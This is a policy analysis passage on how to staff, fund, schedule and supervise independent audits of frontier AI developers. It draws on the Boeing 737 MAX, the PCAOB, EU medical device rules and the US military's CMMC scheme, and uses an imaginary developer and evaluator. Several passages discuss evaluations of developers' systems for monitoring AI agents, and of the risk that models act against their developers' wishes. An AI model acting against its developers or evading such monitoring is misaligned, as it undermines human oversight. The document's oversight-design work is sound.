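A country can act too late even when it has an audit supervisor and a major newspaper has published warnings. Lawmakers should give one body a clear duty to act on credible outside warnings and the power to see the auditor's file and the audited company's records. Its officials should not own shares in AI developers or their main suppliers.

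### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees approve many parts of a design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for judging its safety didn't fully understand the change. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people.

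An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how the software worked and had too few experienced engineers overseeing Boeing. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also had a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of those who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure. Deliberate concealment was partly to blame, since Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. More expertise would have given officials a better chance of asking the right questions.

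The crashes don't prove that regulators should never delegate. The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, and it could hardly have done all the work itself. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and banned manufacturers from interfering with those employees' work.

An AI supervisor could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it accepts tests run by staff of Tarn, the imaginary developer, because none of its own staff can run them. Tarn then lets its model run commands on customers' computers, and describes this in a long update as a minor change. An official who couldn't have designed the original tests is unlikely to see that they no longer cover the main danger. Logothetis, who compares his Board's job to the FAA's job of preventing crashes, says his staff need better technical skills, according to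 CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board’s credibility problem*.

### Tasks for a supervisor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit that could act as quickly as the private sector, but the government would have to approve its standards. It could hold auditors to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation. The PCAOB itself has no authority over AI evaluations, although in November 2026 it named one of its five new enforcement units the "Super Intelligence Unit" (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

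**Inspecting the working papers.** Osier should have to keep a file of its prompts, the full record of every attempt and its messages with Tarn, in addition to the test details that belong in its report. The inspector would try to reach Osier's conclusion from the file alone. If Osier reported thirteen solved tasks and the records show nineteen, the inspector would ask why it left six out. If Osier had AI agents read Tarn's documents, as METR's team did at OpenAI, the file should also show how people checked the agents' work.

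**Rerunning a sample.** A complete file can still record a poor test, so the supervisor should also repeat some evaluations, as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. It should choose most of them by risk and some at random, without telling Osier in advance. If the supervisor re-examined one audit in three and recognised 60 percent of the false reports among them, it would catch one false report in five. At that rate, the penalty in the earlier example had to exceed $50 million. If the supervisor re-examined every audit, a penalty of about $17 million would be enough.

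**Banning consulting for audit clients.** If Osier designed Tarn's filter, it shouldn't test that filter. Desai makes the same point about firms that help design the controls they later review. A broader ban, like the one in the 2002 Act, would also stop Osier from selling Tarn unrelated advice. The fees for that advice could make Osier reluctant to lose Tarn as a client. The ban should cover companies under the same ownership as Osier, because otherwise Osier could move the consulting to a sister firm.

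**Rotating auditors.** Replacing the audit firm brings in people with no reason to defend earlier conclusions, but there may be only two firms that can do the work. A supervisor could instead replace the lead evaluator every three years and keep some of the team, so that the new lead doesn't have to learn Tarn's systems from scratch.

**Sanctioning individuals.** A fine on the firm may hardly affect the person who signed a false report, especially if they have already left. The PCAOB makes firms publicly name the lead partner on each audit and can bar that person from auditing other public companies. An AI supervisor should have the same powers but bar people only for dishonesty or serious carelessness. Few people would agree to lead an evaluation if they risked their careers whenever an attack they hadn't thought of later succeeded.

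The supervisor should publish what it found at each auditor, how it chose the audits it inspected and whether the auditor has fixed the problems. It could keep criticism of an auditor's quality control private while the auditor makes the fixes, as the PCAOB does. The PCAOB allows 12 months, but a developer might release several models in that time, so a deadline of two or three months would suit AI better. The supervisor should tell the developer and the regulator at once about any fault that casts doubt on a model already in use.

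### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Each of the Big Four audits at least hundreds of public companies, so inspectors can examine dozens of audits at each firm and look for patterns. Frontier AI has too few large developers for that. If a supervisor inspected six AI audits and found nothing wrong, the true deficiency rate could still be as high as 39 percent. Readers would learn more from a detailed account of each case than from a percentage, though they could easily guess which developer each account concerned.

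The small market also makes it hard to punish evaluators severely. After Andersen collapsed, companies could still choose among four large firms. But if the supervisor banned the only evaluator qualified to test for biological misuse, it might have to suspend the tests too. The supervisor would therefore be tempted to tolerate poor work, and evaluators would know it.

AI testing is also much younger than accounting. A PCAOB inspector can point to the standard an auditor broke, but two skilled AI evaluators may reasonably disagree about how many attempts to give a model at a task. A supervisor of AI auditors should therefore distinguish carelessness, such as losing test records, from a defensible choice that turned out badly. It should also expect to be wrong sometimes and let auditors publish their objections next to its findings.

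AI auditing has nothing like double-entry bookkeeping, and this may be its most serious difference from financial auditing. When a company sells goods for cash, it records both the sale and the money received, and its bank has a separate record of the deposit. An auditor who doubts the company can ask the bank, which EY failed to do at Wirecard. But if Tarn ran a dangerous-capability test and deleted the result, there would be no second entry to reveal the deletion, and there might be no outsider to ask.

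Records of computing power could fill part of this gap. If Tarn rents its chips, the supplier's bills show how many it used and for how long, and Osier could compare the total with the training runs and tests that Tarn declared. A large undeclared training run would leave chip hours unaccounted for, but a short test that Tarn wanted to hide would use too little computing power to stand out. A developer that owns its data centres would also be supplying both the usage records and the declarations itself.

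An AI supervisor could have one advantage over the PCAOB, whose inspectors have no direct access to a company's books. If the law required Tarn to keep a sealed copy of every model Osier tested, officials could repeat Osier's tests on the same model a year later, with better tools.

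## Building the staff, money and time that a regime needs

A supervisor that repeats the tests run by Osier, the imaginary evaluator, needs staff who can run them too. Accreditation bodies, Osier's competitors and AI developers all want to hire the same people, and the developers can usually pay more.

### How many evaluators a regime needs

A first estimate takes four numbers. Suppose 8 developers each release 5 models a year, each evaluation takes 60 person-weeks (six people for ten weeks), and an evaluator works 44 weeks a year:

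8 × 5 × 60 ÷ 44 ≈ 55 full-time evaluators

Eight developers may be slightly too many, since six companies signed the White House pledge and METR's risk report covered four. Five releases a year is not high, given that Anthropic alone released at least four major models between February and September 2026.

The effort per evaluation is much harder to estimate. METR's *Updates*, a list of the nonprofit's publications, describes a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents that took two people three weeks, or 6 person-weeks. Apollo Research has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, or about 104 person-weeks. METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a METR employee who says some of her colleagues worked on it for "the last few months". If six people worked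 on it full-time for all eleven weeks, it took 66 person-weeks. The highest figure is from Stein and colleagues, who thought that attacking one advanced model might soon occupy 100 people for a month, or about 433 person-weeks.

| Person-weeks per evaluation | Basis | Evaluators for 8 developers | Evaluators for 4 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Test of OpenAI's monitoring | 5 | 3 |
| 60 | The starting assumption | 55 | 27 |
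| 104 | Apollo's project at OpenAI | 95 | 47 |
| 433 | Highest estimate by Stein and colleagues | 394 | 197 |

None of these figures measures the resources a complete evaluation needs. The monitoring test covered one safeguard, so five evaluators would be far too few. Apollo's project covers one kind of danger, but across a whole company rather than a single model. For eight developers, 50 to 100 evaluators seems the most reasonable guess, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

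A regulator could reduce the number of evaluators needed by changing what triggers an evaluation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that, at least for the risk that models act against their developers' wishes, assessing a company periodically is more promising than assessing each model when it goes on sale. Assessing eight developers twice a year, at 104 person-weeks per assessment, would take 38 evaluators, though someone would still have to run shorter tests on the releases in between.

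Other assumptions raise the estimate. Evaluators have to design new tasks because models outgrow the old ones. If that took half their time, the original 55 would rise to 109. Releases also come in clusters. At 40 evaluations a year and ten weeks each, about eight would be under way in an average week, occupying 48 people. If competitors hurried to match one another and twelve evaluations overlapped, the work would require 72 people at once, or some releases would have to wait.

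If each yearly compliance audit took 40 person-weeks, eight audits would add 7 staff. A supervisor that repeated one evaluation in five would need another 11. Allowing 10 more for accreditation and investigations brings the total to 83.

The total also doesn't show whether these people have the right expertise. A country might have 83 evaluators but only two who could judge a test for biological weapons. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role. The Center for Democracy and Technology asks in its guidelines for experts in fields as different as privacy, mental health and cybersecurity, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

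### The evaluators available now

METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. By November, METR listed 27 people as technical staff. They can't spend all their time testing models for a regulator, because METR also does research and investigates incidents. The estimate above assumes 40 evaluations a year, while METR's list of publications for 2026 includes two evaluations of models before release, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two tests of companies' monitoring systems.

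Commercial firms can grow quickly. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which tests how well models do tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. But skill at measuring a model's legal or financial work is only partly useful for testing whether it can attack a power grid. Large firms such as Accenture have far more staff, though few of them have tested a frontier model.

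The UK's AI Security Institute, the largest public evaluator, has reported having more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Together, the institute and METR already have more people than the estimate of 83, but most of them have other work, and the institute's staff answer to the British government, which has its own priorities.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in a weaker position. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft from June, would give the Center $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Center's predecessor. The $100 million would have to cover licensing auditors and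 writing standards as well as testing models.

### Money and pay

Money is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator. In October 2024 it received about $17 million through a group of donors (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). A year later it was seeking about $5 million for each of three areas of work (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised in six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC.

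If each evaluator costs $600,000 a year, including computing and security, 55 evaluators would cost $33 million a year. METR's commitments would cover that for about two years. If eight developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $4.1 million a year. That is about 0.8 percent of revenue for a company just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, and a negligible share for Anthropic.

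This cost includes security. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information. Because evaluators know how to defeat developers' safeguards, even a firm of fifteen people needs someone who works almost entirely on protecting its systems.

METR finds it harder to hire people than to raise money. Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the funds it needed and that the supply of talent was the real limit, although it was offering up to $503,000 a year. METR was more positive in its June report to supporters, writing that it had hired excellent researchers thanks to "strong interest from candidates". Both can be true, since METR could have hired well and still wanted to be several times larger. Barnes's statement is more informative, because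 an organisation that relies on donations would normally rather say that it lacks money.

Developers attract experts from other fields too. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Governments have even more trouble competing. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, about 40 percent of METR's highest offer, so a public supervisor would probably need an exemption to compete.

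Hashim thinks access to the newest systems may attract people even more than the salary. If so, giving evaluators the same access as a developer's own risk staff would improve their recruiting as well as their audits.

Rules on independence make hiring harder. Suppose a law stopped Osier's staff from working for a developer for a year after auditing it. A tester who could earn $500,000 at that developer would lose much of that income during the wait, unless another employer hired her in the meantime. Lawmakers could pay evaluators during the waiting period, as some banks pay departing staff to delay joining a competitor. This would cost less than a regulator might fear, because only the few evaluators who left each year would be paid.

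Evaluators can also share tools. METR released the software it uses to run large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. AI agents may eventually take over more of the work, and if they halved the effort per evaluation, the estimate would fall from 55 to 27. But the METR team that investigated the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on agents and found their judgement poor, so a regulator shouldn't plan on that reduction yet.

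### What a state agency needs

California's Government Operations Agency has to write criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), judge applicants, run the registry of auditors and investigate complaints. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested giving more staff to the standards commission that SB 813 then included, or letting working groups draft the standards. Even without that commission, the Agency has to decide who is competent to test frontier models, so it needs staff who know enough to disagree with an applicant.

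Registration fees can't easily pay for this. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have let the Agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme and keep the money in a separate fund, according to an analysis by the same committee. If the Agency hired four specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, the scheme would cost $1 million a year. If twenty auditors registered, each would have to pay $50,000. Osier could afford that if a developer was paying it well, but a two-person firm that checks hiring software couldn't. The fee would drive small firms out of a field that already has too few auditors.

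Fees on developers are a better source of money. Illinois charges large developers a fee when they file their yearly disclosure statements. Eight developers could cover the same $1 million by paying $125,000 each. Charging developers, much as the American audit supervisor is funded by a levy on public companies, would also keep the agency's income from depending on how many auditors it approves.

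### Medical devices

The European Union has experience with a law that demands more from certifiers while adding to their work. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices, part of the response to the breast implant scandal, made every notified body apply again under stricter rules and required new certificates for devices already on sale.

The regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified by then, compared with more than 50 under the old rules, and only 36 had qualified by the start of 2023. Manufacturers held 22,793 old certificates due to expire between 2022 and May 2024. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 new certificates. Even if all of those had been issued since May 2021, replacing the rest at the same pace would have taken about 15 years. The actual time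 would have been shorter, because the pace was increasing and manufacturers could drop old products, but the notified bodies could not have cleared the queue by 2024.

The EU extended the deadline in 2023 because hospitals would otherwise have lost devices that had worked safely for years. The new deadline was the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for many others. Manufacturers had to apply by May 2024 to qualify, which stopped them from waiting for another extension.

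The scandal justified stricter rules for certifiers, but the EU got the timing wrong. It could have approved enough notified bodies first and then phased out old certificates, starting with those for the most dangerous devices.

### Cybersecurity assessors for the US military

The US defence department announced a certification scheme for its suppliers, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in 2020 because too many suppliers had claimed to protect sensitive information without doing so. Under the first plan, the requirement would have applied to all relevant contracts from October 2025. The department redesigned the scheme in 2021 after complaints about its cost and complexity, and the requirement is now due to apply to all relevant contracts from November 2028.

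The department estimated that 76,598 companies would need a certificate from an outside assessor. About 80 assessment firms were authorised in late 2025. Since a certificate lasts three years, each of those firms would eventually have to certify about 320 companies a year on average, more than one every working day. The work won't all arrive at once, because the scheme is being phased in. Outside certificates are due to become a common condition of new contracts from 10 November 2026.

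Two sensible safeguards slowed the growth in assessors. Government staff must check an assessment firm's own cybersecurity before it can certify anyone, so the number of government staff limits the number of firms. A firm also can't assess a company it helped prepare, and preparing companies is attractive work for the same experts. AI evaluators will face the same choice between preparing a developer and assessing it if developers start hiring them to rehearse audits.

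Redesigning the scheme and writing rules took up most of the three-year postponement, so the shortage wasn't the main cause. But each change of date gave assessors less reason to invest. A firm that trained staff in 2021 for work expected in 2022 had to find something else for them to do.

Assessing frontier AI requires a few dozen very skilled people rather than thousands of ordinary ones, so neither precedent predicts how long the queue for assessments would be. But both suggest that a government should count its qualified assessors before it sets a start date for any requirement that depends on them.

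### The delay to Europe's AI rules

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers delayed them until 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from August 2027 until 2 August 2028.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited the standards bodies' missed deadline and member states' lateness in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and the organisations that would assess products. The missing standards probably mattered more for the first group, because most of those companies can assess themselves but still need to know what to assess. The lack of notified bodies is a bigger problem for products that need an outside certificate.

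The Commission wanted the duties to start once standards and guidance were ready, and by the new dates at the latest, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Fixed dates let auditors plan and hire. If the start depended on standards, companies would have an incentive to slow down the committees that write them, and many committee members work for those companies. The risk is that nobody will be ready when a fixed date arrives and lawmakers will postpone it again.

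A postponement is also worse for frontier AI than for medical devices. On the current trend, AI models will be far more capable at the end of a one-year delay than at the start, whereas a medical device that stays on sale for an extra year does not change.

### A calendar for 2027 to 2029

Recruiting should start first because it takes longest. Evaluators can't be accredited until there is a first set of criteria, and they can't do thorough work until they have a legal right of access. A regulator shouldn't make a model's release depend on an evaluation until several evaluators have shown that they can finish one on time. The supervisor can start a little later than the auditors, but it should be in place when they sign their first reports.

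| Date | Already scheduled | What should be ready |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Illinois starts to require disclosure statements and fees from large developers | Money for trainees at evaluators and for the first technical staff at state agencies |
| 1 May 2027 | California publishes its criteria for IVOs | A first version of the tests, and an application form |
| Autumn 2027 | Nothing | Trial audits without penalties, watched by California officials |
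| December 2027 | California opens its registry, and the EU's rules for listed high-risk uses begin | Provisional designation of the first IVOs |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audits begin | Rules on which conflicts of interest disqualify an auditor |
| August 2028 | The EU's rules for AI in products begin | A supervisor that inspects the first Illinois audits |
| 1 January 2029 | Unregistered audits become illegal in California | Approval before release for the most capable models, if the trials went well |

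The first conflict is between the Illinois and California schedules, because California's criteria will appear only eight months before the Illinois duty begins. If the Agency took nine months to examine an applicant, including watching it do a real evaluation, the first designation would come in February 2028, too late for a developer choosing an auditor for January. The Agency could grant provisional designations, limited to one kind of test and lasting a year, after reading an applicant's past reports and interviewing its staff. It could then finish the full examination during the first audits.

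A California law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. If it required audits immediately, unregistered auditors could carry them out for a year, because registration doesn't become compulsory until January 2029. The legislature should bring the registration date forward in the same bill.

In Europe, the extended deadlines for medical devices fall at the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, and the rules for AI in products begin between them, in August 2028. Some notified bodies may have to do both kinds of work for the same manufacturers in the same months. Designating more notified bodies in 2027 would help, provided that countries don't lower their requirements to do it.

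Congress could disrupt the American schedule by overriding state laws on AI model development for three years, as the June discussion draft proposes. If a bill with that clause passed in 2027, it could stop the Illinois audits just before they began, while the federal Center was still hiring people to license auditors. Congress could avoid a gap in audits by leaving state audit duties in force until the Center had licensed a minimum number of IVOs, for example two for each major risk.

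Each law should also say what happens if there are too few evaluators when its evaluation requirement takes effect. The regulator could assign the available evaluators to the most capable models first and ask government testers to help. Developers of less capable models could rely on their own tests in the meantime, provided they kept a sealed copy of each model for an evaluator to examine later. This would be better than waiving the evaluation, which would reward developers for the shortage, or postponing it for everyone, which would exempt even the most dangerous models.
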